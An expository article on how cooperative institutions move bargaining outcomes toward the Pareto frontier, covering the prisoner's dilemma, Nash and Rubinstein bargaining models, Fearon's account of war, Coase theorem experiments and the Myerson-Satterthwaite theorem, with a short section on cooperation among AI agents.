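# How cooperative institutions move bargaining outcomes toward the Pareto frontier

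## What is the Pareto frontier of a bargain, and what counts as a cooperative institution?

Two or more parties bargain when each could gain from an agreement but they want different terms. They often end up with an outcome when another was available that all of them would have preferred. For example, two firms may fight a lawsuit that costs them more than the sum in dispute, or fishing crews may empty a bay that could have fed all of them for decades. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has terms for these failures and models of the rules, norms, contracts and third parties that can prevent them.

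### Payoffs, the frontier and one small game

A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one party, by that party's own standards. The feasible set contains every combination of payoffs the parties could reach. The disagreement point is the combination in this set that they receive if they reach no agreement.

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and no party worse off. The name comes from Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923), an Italian engineer and economist. The Pareto frontier is the set of feasible outcomes from which no Pareto improvement is possible. Economists call these outcomes efficient. An outcome inside the frontier is wasteful because someone could have done better without making anyone else worse off.

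The prisoner's dilemma shows how sensible people end up with an outcome inside the Pareto frontier. Two players, A and B, each choose to cooperate or to defect, without knowing the other's choice. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A does better by defecting either way, and since the game is symmetric, so does B. Both defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

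Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting alone. A social dilemma is a game like this one, in which each player does best by defecting, but all are better off if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects.

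Three of the four outcomes in the table are on the frontier, including (3, 0), where A takes everything, because any change from there would leave A worse off. Efficiency is therefore a weak test, since it rules out waste but not lopsided or even cruel results. Endörfer and Larue, in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, raise this objection to a theory of business ethics built on Pareto efficiency, arguing that even perfectly competitive markets with efficient outcomes can allow significant harms. The test also ignores everyone outside the bargain. In the story that gave the game its name, for example, the players are two suspects who "cooperate" by both keeping silent in front of the police.

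If the players can tie their choices to a shared lottery, such as a coin flip, they can also reach averages of the four outcomes. The frontier is then a bent line from (0, 3) through (2, 2) to (3, 0). Neither player would agree to less than the 1 they get from mutual defection, so the part of the frontier that a voluntary bargain could reach runs from (1, 2.5) through (2, 2) to (2.5, 1).

### Toward the frontier, along it, and outward

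People who argue about whether an institution is "good for everyone" are often talking about different effects it can have on a bargain.

A cooperative institution can move the outcome toward the frontier. Suppose an outside authority fines anyone who defects 1.5. Defecting against a cooperator now yields 1.5 instead of 3, which is less than the 2 from cooperating. Defecting against a defector yields −0.5, which is less than the 0 from cooperating. Both players therefore cooperate, and the outcome moves from (1, 1) to (2, 2) without anyone being fined.

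A cooperative institution can also move the outcome along the frontier. Take a rule under which both players cooperate three times out of four, and the fourth time A cooperates while B defects. A averages 1.5 and B averages 2.25. This is efficient, and both players still prefer it to (1, 1). But compared with (2, 2), A loses 0.5 and B gains only 0.25, and the Pareto test cannot rank the two outcomes. The political scientist Stephen Krasner argued that much international politics is a contest over which point on the frontier is chosen. A single rule can move the outcome both toward the frontier and along it. If both players used to defect, someone who introduces this rule can truthfully say that it benefits both, even though it gives B more of the gains.

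Finally, an institution can enlarge the feasible set, which moves the frontier outward. The shared lottery above was a small example. *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria* (Hindriks and Guala, 2014) gives another. Two people each decide whether to use a piece of land. If both use it, they fight and get 0 each. If neither does, each gets 1. If only one uses it, the user gets 2 and the other gets 1. Each would like to be the user, and nothing tells them apart. If they choose independently and both follow the same plan, the only equilibrium is for each to use the land with probability 1/2, which gives each an average of 1. Suppose they instead follow a convention that whoever arrived first uses the land. Neither gains by breaking it while the other follows it, and if each is equally likely to arrive first, each averages 1.5. They could not both get 1.5 from unconditional plans such as "always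 use" or "never use".

Cooperation can enlarge the feasible set in many other ways. The philosopher Joseph Heath lists five in his essay *The Benefits of Cooperation*, summarised in the blog post *51. Types of Cooperation* (Crawl Across the Ocean, 2010): economies of scale, trade, risk sharing, information sharing, and self-binding (getting others to stop you from doing what you know you will regret). Competitive markets provably reach an efficient outcome under certain conditions, including constant returns to scale, equal information and a complete set of insurance markets. Heath argues that these conditions assume every benefit other than trade is either impossible or already free. An outcome can therefore be efficient relative to a feasible set that a different institution would have made larger.

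Enlarging the set in one direction can shrink it in another. Heath's example is the enclosure of the English commons. Private plots gave each owner a reason to improve the land and made specialisation and trade easier, but they also removed the protection villagers had when their living did not depend on a single plot.

### When is a rule an institution?

Heath starts from an idea he finds throughout social contract theory. People who each pursue only their own preferences end up with an outcome worse for everyone than some other possible outcome, so they have reason to accept constraints on their actions. On this account, an institution is a set of norms that codifies these constraints, and its purpose is to secure gains in Pareto efficiency.

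That describes what institutions do, but not why anyone would obey them. The most widely cited definition, the economist Douglass North's "the rules of the game", has the same gap, since many rules have no effect. Hindriks and Guala mention a French law of 1799 that forbade women to wear trousers and was still in place in 2010, long after anyone had tried to apply it. They also discuss American highways where the official limit is 65 miles per hour but the limit people observe is about 75, because drivers know that the police tolerate small excesses and fine large ones.

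Greif and Kingston (2011) conclude in *Institutions* that people are motivated to follow rules by what they expect others to do. Americans drive on the right because they expect other drivers to do so and want to avoid a crash. A legislature could enact a rule that women drive on the right and men on the left, but nobody would have a reason to follow it. The expectations must also cover police and judges, who choose how to act just as drivers do.

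The argument extends to groups that write their own rules. *The Rules of the Game* (Shepsle, 2016) describes a hypothetical manoeuvre in the United States Senate. The Senate's standing rules continue from one Congress to the next, and ending debate on a change to them takes a two-thirds vote. But a majority leader could announce on the first day that this is a new Senate with no rules yet, and if a simple majority backed him, the old rules would be gone. Such rules therefore last only as long as enough members prefer keeping them to breaking them. On this view, an institution is itself an equilibrium of a larger game in which the players can also break or rewrite the rules.

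So in the prisoner's dilemma, telling both players to cooperate achieves nothing if the table above describes their whole situation, because each still gains by defecting. The situation has to change to include something more, such as a fine, a next round in which the other player can retaliate, or an audience that will remember. Cooperating can then be each player's best response in the larger game, though whoever collects a fine also needs a reason to collect it.

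But not every equilibrium is an institution. Hindriks and Guala argue that mutual defection is an equilibrium but not an institution, since each player can defect without thinking about the other. They reserve the term "institution" for rules that people can express in symbols and that help them coordinate on one of several equilibria through a shared signal.

A somewhat looser definition works better for bargaining, because the term must also cover one-off contracts and hired go-betweens. A cooperative institution is a rule, norm, contract or third party that changes what agents can do, know or expect, so that mutually better outcomes become stable. Not every institution fits this definition. Greif and Kingston point out that nothing guarantees efficient rules, and that those with political power may choose rules that benefit themselves at the expense of society as a whole. Heath's account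 therefore works better as a description of what institutions can do for people than as an explanation of why we have the ones we do.

### Why agents stop short

According to the usual textbook form of the Coase theorem, parties would take a better agreement if one were available and bargaining were costless. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, examined why parties fail to do so in the case of war. He asked why rational states fight when both sides know in advance that war is costly.

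In his example, two states dispute the division of $100. Either can go to war, which costs each side $20 and gives each a 50 percent chance of taking the whole sum. War is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 − 20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than $30. In the general case, *p* is the chance that state A wins, and *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> are the two sides' costs of war as fractions of the prize. If both states are risk-neutral, they both prefer peace at any share for A between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The width of that range is *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>, the total cost of the war. The range is wider if the states dislike risk.

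So the fact that each side expected to gain from a war doesn't explain why they fought. We still have to explain why they failed to find or keep a bargain inside the range. Fearon thinks there are essentially two good answers, and both apply well beyond war.

One obstacle is enforcement. The parties can see the better agreement, but at least one of them would have an incentive to break it later, and no authority would prevent that. Fearon's leading case is preventive war. A rising state would promise not to exploit its future strength, but a declining state has no reason to believe the promise, so it may attack while it still can. The prisoner's dilemma is a simple version of the same problem, because both players have complete information but cannot rely on each other to cooperate.

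The other is private information. If each state is certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 gives both of them that much. Fearon argues that fully rational parties with the same information would agree on the odds, so this kind of disagreement must come from something only one side knows. A state that overstates its strength or resolve may get a better deal, so neither has much reason to believe what the other claims. On Fearon's account, private information leads to war only because of this incentive to misrepresent it, since the states could otherwise resolve their disagreement by telling each other what they know.

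Bargaining can also fail because of selection, the problem of settling on one efficient agreement when there are many. Fearon's third candidate was instead indivisibility, the possibility that some prizes, such as a throne, allow no compromise. He found it less compelling because parties can usually add a payment, link the dispute to another one, or draw lots, as some Mafia families did over construction contracts. Powell (2006) went further and argued that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. Drawing lots for a throne, for example, helps only if the loser accepts the result.

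Choosing among efficient deals is a problem even for parties who can divide the prize as finely as they like. In the $100 example, ($31, $69) and ($69, $31) both waste nothing and beat war, but each state wants the other to accept the $31. Fearon shows that acceptable splits exist, but he doesn't single one out. The land game has the same problem in a simpler form. If each person insists on being the one who uses the land, they end up at (0, 0), the worst outcome available, even though neither lied or broke a promise. How often rational parties would lose a deal this way depends on the bargaining model.

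Different bargaining problems need different remedies. Full disclosure would not help players in the prisoner's dilemma, because they already know each other's payoffs. A seller can still lose a sale by overstating the lowest price they would accept, even if a court enforces every contract.

### Why the question now arises for AI agents

Most of this theory was developed with people, firms and states in mind. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed that artificial intelligence research should study cooperation as a subject in its own right. They named four capabilities that cooperation requires: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and institutions, which for them range from informal norms to legal systems. Understanding and communication mainly address the information problem, while commitment mainly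 addresses enforcement. Institutions differ from the other three because they belong to a whole population of agents and can supply what its members lack individually.

Dafoe and colleagues take their examples from traffic. A driver waiting for a parking space would let other cars past if their drivers could commit to not taking the space, which is a commitment problem between a few people. At the scale of a city, Dafoe and colleagues ask whether some joint policies would be a Pareto improvement on what drivers reach without coordination, and whether a navigation app could bring those policies about while still giving each driver a reason to follow it. This is a prisoner's dilemma with thousands of players, in which the app would be the cooperative institution.

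Another reason they give to care is that AI agents will often act for particular people while affecting others. Agents acting for different users can have partly opposed aims, so trust, deception and commitment matter between programs as they do between people. The field has since moved toward agents that use a large language model to make decisions. *Cooperative Infrastructure*, an online course from the charity Cooperative AI Foundation, covers contracts, mediators, norms and reputation systems for AI agents, and its readings include experiments with language-model agents.

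Some human institutions do not carry over to AI agents without extra work. Reputation has to attach to an identifiable agent, and the course suggests that verifiable agent IDs could make reputation and norm enforcement more practical. Centralised remedies need a party with enough control over the agents' environment to set its rules, and the Cooperative AI Foundation adds that any such party may have no motive to promote cooperation. Better cooperation can also harm some people. Dafoe and colleagues warn that agents can use the same skills to exclude outsiders, and that some of those skills are closely related to coercion.

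## What do the standard bargaining models predict, and what do they assume?

Economists predict the outcome of a bargain in two main ways. One is to list the properties a reasonable agreement should have and find the outcome that has all of them. The other is to write down the moves open to the parties, such as offers and refusals, and solve the resulting game. The mathematician John Nash did both in the early 1950s, and most later models build on his. These models usually predict an outcome on the Pareto frontier, but they assume that the parties will carry out whatever they agree to.

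### Nash's solution

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked how much two people should expect to gain from a chance to cooperate. He assumed that both are highly rational, bargain equally well and know each other's preferences. They can also agree to draw lots, so the feasible set contains every average of the outcomes in it.

His solution rests on four conditions, or axioms. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives them these names:

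- Pareto optimality: the agreement lies on the Pareto frontier.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both parties get the same payoff.
- Scale invariance: measuring one party's payoffs in different units, or from a different zero, does not change which deal they reach.
- Contraction independence: if some deals become impossible, but the one the parties would have chosen is still available, they still choose it.

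Nash proved that only one rule satisfies all four axioms. Under that rule, the parties choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point, (*u*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>A</sub>) × (*u*<sub>B</sub> − *d*<sub>B</sub>), where *u* is a party's payoff from the deal and *d* is its payoff from disagreement.

For example, suppose the feasible set of payoffs for A and B has corners at (0, 0), (0, 6), (8, 4) and (10, 0), and they get (0, 0) if they disagree. Along the frontier, B loses 1 for every 4 that A gains between (0, 6) and (8, 4), and 2 for every 1 that A gains between (8, 4) and (10, 0). The product of their payoffs is 20 at (4, 5), 32 at (8, 4) and 18 at (9, 2). It is highest at (8, 4), which is the Nash solution.

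Nash's proof shows where the product comes from. Scale invariance allows us to divide A's payoffs by 8 and B's by 4. The corners other than (0, 0) become (0, 1.5), (1, 1) and (1.25, 0), and no point in the set has payoffs that add up to more than 2. Suppose A and B instead faced a larger problem, in which they could reach any pair of non-negative payoffs that adds up to 2 or less. This problem is symmetric, so by symmetry and Pareto optimality they would choose (1, 1). The real problem is the larger one with some deals removed, and (1, 1) is still available, so by contraction independence they choose it again. In the original units, (1, 1) is (8, 4). The same steps work for other problems, because if the point with the highest product is rescaled to (1, 1), no point in the set can have payoffs that add up to more than 2.

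In Nash's example, two people, Bill and Jack, can swap nine objects but have no money. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units and Jack gains 5. The ball is worth 2 units to Bill and only 1 to Jack, so handing it over lowers the total gain by 1, but Bill needs some way to compensate Jack. If they had money and each unit was worth a dollar to both of them, Bill would keep the ball and the total gain would rise from 17 to 18. The Nash solution would then give each of them 9, so Bill would gain less than he did without money.

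### Two other solutions

One general problem with Nash's solution is that a party can lose when better deals become available, as Bill did. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different set of four axioms that also leads to a unique solution. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution starts from each party's aspiration payoff, the most that party could get from any deal that leaves the other no worse off than disagreement. It then gives both parties the same fraction of their aspiration payoffs, as large as possible. In the worked problem, A's aspiration payoff is 10 and B's is 6, so the fraction is about 71 percent and the payoffs are roughly (7.06, 4.24).

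The egalitarian solution, which Kalai introduced in 1977, gives both parties the same gain over disagreement and makes that gain as large as possible. In this example, the solution is (4.8, 4.8).

All three outcomes are on the frontier. To see which axioms separate them, it helps to change the problem slightly and recalculate.

| | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
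| Original problem | (8, 4) | (7.06, 4.24) | (4.8, 4.8) |
| The deal (5, 6) becomes possible | (7, 4.67) | (7.37, 4.42) | (5.6, 5.6) |
| Deals worth more than 4.5 to B become impossible | (8, 4) | (8.16, 3.67) | (4.5, 4.5) |
| B's payoffs double because of a change of units (results in the old units) | (8, 4) | (7.06, 4.24) | (8, 4) |

When (5, 6) becomes possible, the feasible set grows and neither party's aspiration changes, yet A's payoff under the Nash solution falls from 8 to 7. This violates individual monotonicity, the axiom that a party should not lose when the feasible set grows and the other party's aspiration stays the same. Kalai and Smorodinsky kept Nash's first three axioms and replaced contraction independence with individual monotonicity.

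The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution has the opposite problem, as the third row shows. The cap on B's payoff leaves the old deal of (7.06, 4.24) available, but it lowers B's aspiration from 6 to 4.5, so B ends up with less and A with more. Someone who thinks that unchosen deals are irrelevant will find this hard to accept. A would also lose if the parties lifted the cap, even though the feasible set would grow.

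Under the egalitarian solution, neither party ever loses when the feasible set grows. But the solution is not scale invariant, because it compares A's gains directly with B's. In the last row, only the units for B's payoffs change, yet the result moves from (4.8, 4.8) to (8, 4). The egalitarian solution can also stop short of the frontier. With the cap in place, it gives (4.5, 4.5), although A could have had 6 without reducing B's payoff.

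Under the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, a party can have good reason to oppose an institution that enlarges the feasible set. Two parties who both want a fair outcome can also disagree about which solution is fair.

The predicted outcome also depends on the parties' attitudes to risk. Kıbrıs gives an example in which the European Union and a candidate country bargain over the tariff the candidate will charge on European goods, on a scale from 0 to 1. If both are risk-neutral, all three solutions give a tariff of 1/2. If the candidate is risk-averse, with a payoff equal to the square root of the tariff, the tariff falls to 1/3 under the Nash solution and 0.38 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Because risk aversion hurts the candidate, it would gain by pretending to be less risk-averse than it is. Nash's assumption that the parties know each other's preferences rules this out.

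### The demand game

The axioms describe an agreement but not how the parties reach it. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) therefore added a model of the negotiation. In its simplest form, two players each demand a payoff at the same time and cannot back down. If the demands are compatible, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise both get their disagreement payoffs.

Suppose two players each demand a share of $100, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than $100. Demands of $50 and $50 are a Nash equilibrium, because a player who asks for more gets nothing and a player who asks for less gets less. The same is true of $90 and $10, and of every other pair of demands that adds up to exactly $100. But both players demanding the full $100 is also an equilibrium. They get nothing, and neither can do better by changing only their own demand, because the other's demand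 leaves nothing to claim.

So the demand game isolates the problem of equilibrium selection. The players know each other's payoffs, and any deal they make is binding. They can still end up at the disagreement point, because neither can tell which equilibrium the other has in mind.

Nash narrowed down the equilibria by making the players slightly unsure where the frontier lies. In the worked problem, let *p* be the chance that a pair of demands is feasible. A chooses *u*<sub>A</sub> to maximise *u*<sub>A</sub> × *p*, and B chooses *u*<sub>B</sub> to maximise *u*<sub>B</sub> × *p*. The pair of demands with the highest value of *u*<sub>A</sub> × *u*<sub>B</sub> × *p* is an equilibrium, because if either player could gain by changing only their own demand, that change would raise this product too. As the uncertainty shrinks, *p* gets close to 1 for almost every feasible pair, and the equilibrium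 approaches the Nash solution, the feasible point where *u*<sub>A</sub> × *u*<sub>B</sub> is highest.

Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, prove that every equilibrium with some chance of agreement approaches the same point. The proof does not cover equilibria in which both players demand so much that agreement is impossible, so it identifies which deal to expect if there is one but does not guarantee a deal.

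### Alternating offers

Real bargainers can usually make another offer after a refusal. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) studied two players who take turns proposing how to split a pie of size 1. The other player accepts or refuses each offer. After a refusal the roles switch, and this can go on forever. In the best-known version, a share in the next round is worth only *d* times as much as the same share now, where *d* is a number between 0 and 1 called the discount factor.

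Rubinstein looked for subgame-perfect equilibria, in which each player's plan is a best response from every point in the game onward. This excludes empty threats. If a player threatens to refuse anything below 90 percent but would be better off accepting less when the time comes, the other player can ignore the threat.

Suppose whoever proposes expects a share *x*. If the responder refuses, they become the proposer one round later and expect *x* then, which is worth *dx* now. The responder will therefore accept *dx*, and the proposer has no reason to offer more. The proposer keeps 1 − *dx*, so *x* = 1 − *dx*, which gives *x* = 1/(1 + *d*). With *d* = 0.9, the proposer gets about 0.526 and the responder about 0.474. The responder accepts the first offer, so the players lose nothing to delay.

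This argument assumes that every proposer can expect the same share. Shaked and Sutton proved this, and Binmore and colleagues reproduce the proof. Let *M* be the largest share a proposer could get in any subgame-perfect equilibrium, and *m* the smallest. A responder who refuses can get at most *dM*, so the proposer can always secure 1 − *dM*, which means *m* ≥ 1 − *dM*. A responder who refuses can also get at least *dm*, so *M* ≤ 1 − *dm*. Substituting the first inequality into the second gives *M* ≤ 1 − *d* + *d*²*M*, and therefore *M* ≤ 1/(1 + *d*). The first inequality then gives *m* ≥ 1/(1 + *d*). Since *m* cannot exceed *M*, both equal 1/(1 + *d*), so there is only one equilibrium.

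Patience is a source of bargaining power. If the players have different discount factors, the first proposer gets (1 − *d*<sub>2</sub>)/(1 − *d*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub>), where *d*<sub>1</sub> is the proposer's discount factor and *d*<sub>2</sub> is the responder's. A proposer with a discount factor of 0.9 who faces a responder with 0.8 gets about 0.71. If they swap discount factors, the proposer gets only about 0.36.

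An outside alternative changes the split only if it is worth more than what a party would get by staying. Suppose both discount factors are 0.9 and the responder can leave and get 0.3 from someone else. The responder would get 0.474 by staying, so the threat to leave is not credible and the split does not change. If the alternative is worth 0.6, the proposer has to match it and keeps 0.4. Binmore and colleagues point out that economists who model wage negotiations often use the parties' outside opportunities as the disagreement point. Under Binmore and colleagues' analysis, the disagreement point for bargaining during a strike should be what the two sides receive while the strike lasts.

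Rubinstein's model also gives nearly the same answer as Nash's axioms when the players don't mind waiting but each refusal carries a small risk that the talks collapse for good. In the worked problem, with a 10 percent risk, the players agree on about (8.12, 3.76) if A makes the first offer and about (7.31, 4.17) if B does. With a 1 percent risk, the two outcomes are (8.01, 3.98) and (7.93, 4.02). As the risk approaches zero, the outcome approaches the Nash solution, (8, 4), whoever goes first.

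The prediction of immediate agreement is more fragile than it looks. Binmore and colleagues describe several small changes that undo it or make the division unpredictable:

- If each round costs both players the same fixed amount, instead of shrinking the value of their shares, there are many equilibria. When that amount is at most a third of the pie, the players refuse some offers in some of these equilibria, so they waste part of the gains.
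- If the players divide a dollar in whole cents and *d* is above 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium outcome.
- If three players take turns and all have to agree, any division can be an equilibrium outcome once *d* is at least 1/2.

In the fixed-cost case, two rational players who know everything about each other can still reach an inefficient outcome. Binmore and colleagues therefore question the common claim that such players must reach the frontier when bargaining costs are negligible.

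People in laboratory versions of these games also depart from the predictions. Their behavior depends on the number of rounds, their experience with the game and what they consider fair.

### Who enforces the deal?

Nash's axiomatic model assumes efficiency as one of its axioms. In the demand game, only some equilibria are efficient. In Rubinstein's model, efficiency is a result that depends on complete information and on how delay reduces the players' payoffs. If the players have private information, even the best available procedure may waste some of the gains.

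None of these models explains why the parties keep their agreement. Nash wrote in his 1953 paper that the agreement "should be assumed to be enforceable". In Rubinstein's model, the game ends when a player accepts an offer and both players receive their shares, so neither can take the whole pie after agreeing to divide it.

The prisoner's dilemma shows why it matters that these models assume binding agreements. If mutual defection is the disagreement point, the problem is symmetric, so the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all give (2, 2). But without enforcement, both players defect and get (1, 1). The bargaining solutions correctly identify the deal the players would make if they could bind themselves, but the prediction applies only when a court, a fine or some other cooperative institution enforces that deal.

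Enforcement can also apply to threats. In his 1953 paper, Nash also let each player commit in advance to a strategy to carry out if the talks failed. These threats set the disagreement point, and the demand game then decides the deal. Binmore and colleagues stress that the result is meaningless unless the threats are binding. The ability to make binding commitments does not always benefit both parties. In a model by Vincent Crawford (1982), bargainers commit to opening demands before they know how hard it would be to back down. They sometimes reach an impasse, and making it harder to back down does not necessarily make an impasse less likely.

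### The Coase theorem in the laboratory

The economist Ronald Coase made a similar argument about law in his 1960 article *The Problem of Social Cost*. Suppose that water from an uphill property does $100 of damage to the property below, and a wall that would stop it costs $50. If the uphill owner is liable for the damage, they build the wall to avoid paying $100. If they are not liable, the downhill owner pays for the wall, because $50 is less than $100. The wall goes up either way, and the liability rule only affects who pays for it. If the wall cost more than the damage, nobody would build it under either rule.

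*Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights* (Bar-Gill and Engel, 2016) states the Coase theorem with five conditions: property rights are perfect, contracts are perfectly enforceable, transaction costs are zero, each party's preferences are common knowledge, and the parties are rational. Under these conditions, the initial allocation of rights affects how the parties share the gains but not whether the outcome is efficient. Coase himself thought that real-world transaction costs are rarely low enough for the theorem to hold.

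Hoffman and Spitzer (1982), in *The Coase Theorem*, tested the claim in a laboratory. They read Coase as also assuming that each bargain has two parties, that markets are competitive and that courts cost nothing to use. In the best-known version of their experiment, a coin toss made one member of each pair the "controller", who could pick an outcome alone and take $12, leaving the other with nothing. If the two cooperated, they could choose an outcome worth $14 in total and divide it as they liked. They bargained face to face, knowing all the payoffs, and the experimenter paid them according to the agreement they signed.

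All three bargaining solutions predict the same split here. The disagreement point is ($12, $0) and cooperation adds $2, so the controller should get $13 and the other player $1. Most pairs chose the $14 outcome, which supports the Coase theorem's prediction that people will find the efficient outcome. But they typically took $7 each, which counts against the standard account of how people divide the gains, because controllers accepted $5 less than they could have taken without any agreement. The experiment also met the condition about enforceable contracts, since the experimenter enforced agreements as a court would.

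Later experiments relaxed some of the other conditions. Hoffman and Spitzer (1986), in *Experimental Tests of the Coase Theorem with Large Bargaining Groups*, moved beyond two-person bargains. They also listed a further condition, the absence of wealth effects, which means that receiving a legal right must not make someone so much richer that it changes what they are willing to pay for things. Coursey, Hoffman and Spitzer (1987), in *Fear and Loathing in the Coase Theorem*, had people bargain over physical discomfort. This is closer to many real disputes, since an experimenter can show both sides a table of cash payoffs but not how unpleasant something is for the other person. They describe the earlier experiments as confirming the theorem, both in settings that mimic perfect markets and in extensions beyond them. Hoffman and Spitzer had run those experiments, so this is partly an assessment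 of their own work.

Bar-Gill and Engel examined whether perfect property rights are necessary for efficient bargaining. In their experiment, property rights had only a limited effect on efficiency, which suggests that people can often reach a good deal without first settling who owns what. Because the study was about property rights, it is not evidence that bargainers could also do without enforceable contracts.

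## Can institutions overcome private information?

Suppose a used bicycle is worth $80 to a buyer, and its owner would sell it for anything above $60. Any price in between would leave both better off. But each knows only their own figure and hopes to get a better price by misstating it. If the buyer claims to have a limit of $65 and the owner claims to need at least $75, they make no deal and miss out on a combined gain of $20.

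Nash and Rubinstein avoided this problem by assuming that both sides know each other's preferences. Without that assumption, many bargains lose some of the possible gains under any procedure, unless an institution changes the bargaining situation itself.

### Why it pays to misstate a value

Let *v* be the most the buyer would pay for an object and *c* the least the seller would accept. Each party knows their own number and thinks the other's is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Both write down a price in secret. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. Otherwise the seller keeps the object.

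If the seller always asks for exactly *c* and the buyer's value is 0.8, an honest bid of 0.8 wins the object 80 percent of the time at an average price of 0.6, so the buyer expects to gain 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. A bid of 0.53 wins only 53 percent of the time, but the average price falls to 0.4, and the expected gain rises to about 0.21. Possajennikov and Saran (2023) describe this tradeoff in *(In)efficiency in private value bargaining with naive players*, where a trader who misstates their value gets better terms but is less likely to trade. Bidding slightly below their true value always raises the buyer's expected gain, because they lose only trades that were worth almost nothing to them and pay less in all the others.

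The seller has the same reason to exaggerate. The economists Chatterjee and Samuelson found an equilibrium in which the seller asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4 and the buyer bids 2*v*/3 + 1/12. The buyer then faces an asking price that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1/4 and 11/12. A bid of *b* in that range succeeds with probability (3/2)(*b* − 1/4), at an average price of 3*b*/4 + 1/16. The buyer's expected gain is therefore (3/2)(*b* − 1/4)(*v* − 3*b*/4 − 1/16), which is highest at *b* = 2*v*/3 + 1/12. The same calculation with the roles reversed gives the seller's ask.

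With these bids, the parties trade only if *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4. A buyer with a value of 0.8 bids about 0.62 and a seller with a cost of 0.6 asks for 0.65, so they miss a trade worth 0.2.

The buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost in half of all meetings, by 1/3 on average, so perfect trading would yield an average gain of 1/6 per meeting. In the equilibrium, the parties trade in 9/32 of all meetings and gain 1/2 on average when they do, for an average gain of 9/64 per meeting. That is 27/32, or about 84 percent, of the possible gains. They miss 7 out of every 16 worthwhile trades, but these are the least valuable ones.

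### The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

Perhaps a cleverer procedure would do better than sealed bids. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that none can recover all of the gains. They considered one buyer and one seller of a single indivisible object. Each party's value is an independent random draw, every value in a party's range is possible, and the two ranges overlap. Both parties are risk-neutral, and a dollar is worth the same to them whether or not they have the object. Under these conditions, no procedure can satisfy all four of the following requirements:

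- Efficiency: the object changes hands whenever the buyer's value is higher than the seller's, and never when it is lower.
- Incentive compatibility: each party does best by reporting their true value, if they expect the other to do the same.
- Individual rationality: whatever their value turns out to be, each party expects to do at least as well as they would without trading.
- No outside money: the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays.

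Myerson and Satterthwaite use the revelation principle to justify requiring honest reports, even though hardly any real negotiation gets them. For any equilibrium of any procedure, such as a month of haggling, a coordinator could ask both parties for their values in confidence, work out what they would have done in that equilibrium, and carry out the result. If a party could gain by lying to the coordinator, they could also have gained by haggling differently, so the haggling would not have been in equilibrium. Every equilibrium of every procedure therefore has an honest counterpart with the same outcomes, so showing that no honest procedure works is enough to show that no procedure does.

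The rest of the proof adds up the gains needed to keep traders honest. Suppose a procedure always trades when *v* is above *c*, with both values again equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A seller with a cost of 0.50 could claim a cost of 0.51. They would then sell in 49 percent of meetings, on the same terms as a seller whose cost really was 0.51, but each sale would cost them 0.01 less. To keep them honest, the procedure must let them gain at least 0.49 × 0.01 more than the 0.51 seller. The 0.51 seller needs a similar premium over the 0.52 seller, and so on up to a cost of 1, where individual rationality requires a gain of at least 0.

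These premiums add up to an expected gain of at least (1 − *c*)²/2 for a seller with cost *c*, which averages 1/6 over all possible costs. By the same argument, a buyer with value *v* must expect at least *v*²/2, which also averages 1/6. Together the two parties need at least 1/3 on average, but their trades create only 1/6, so the procedure runs a deficit.

For other distributions, the shortfall is the chance that the seller's cost is below a price *t* times the chance that the buyer's value is above *t*, integrated over every *t* in the overlap between the two ranges. The shortfall is positive whenever the ranges overlap. If the buyer's lowest possible value were above the seller's highest possible cost, any fixed price between the two would always produce a trade, and neither party would need an incentive to be honest.

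Myerson and Satterthwaite also worked out how much a procedure can achieve. In the example, the trades that occur must be worth at least 1/2 on average under any rules. Trading whenever *v* is above *c* gives an average of only 1/3, so any workable procedure has to give up many small trades. They proved that the sealed-bid equilibrium gives up as little as possible, so no procedure can capture more than 84 percent of the gains. A fixed price of 1/2, which each party can only accept or refuse, gives neither party a reason to lie but captures just 75 percent.

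The theorem is sensitive to its conditions. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3, each with probability 1/2. A fixed price of 2 then produces every worthwhile trade. If every value in between is also possible, however unlikely, full efficiency is again impossible. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that two privately informed parties can trade efficiently if they are sufficiently risk-averse or if wealth affects their choices strongly enough. They argue that realistic levels of risk aversion can suffice, which would limit how well the theorem applies to large purchases.

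Even when an efficient equilibrium exists, people may not find it. Possajennikov and Saran ran an experiment in which the seller's cost was 10 or 70 and the buyer's value was 30 or 90. All worthwhile trades occur if low-cost sellers and low-value buyers name 30, and high-cost sellers and high-value buyers name 70. The participants did not settle on these prices. They mostly shaded their bids and adjusted them according to what had worked before.

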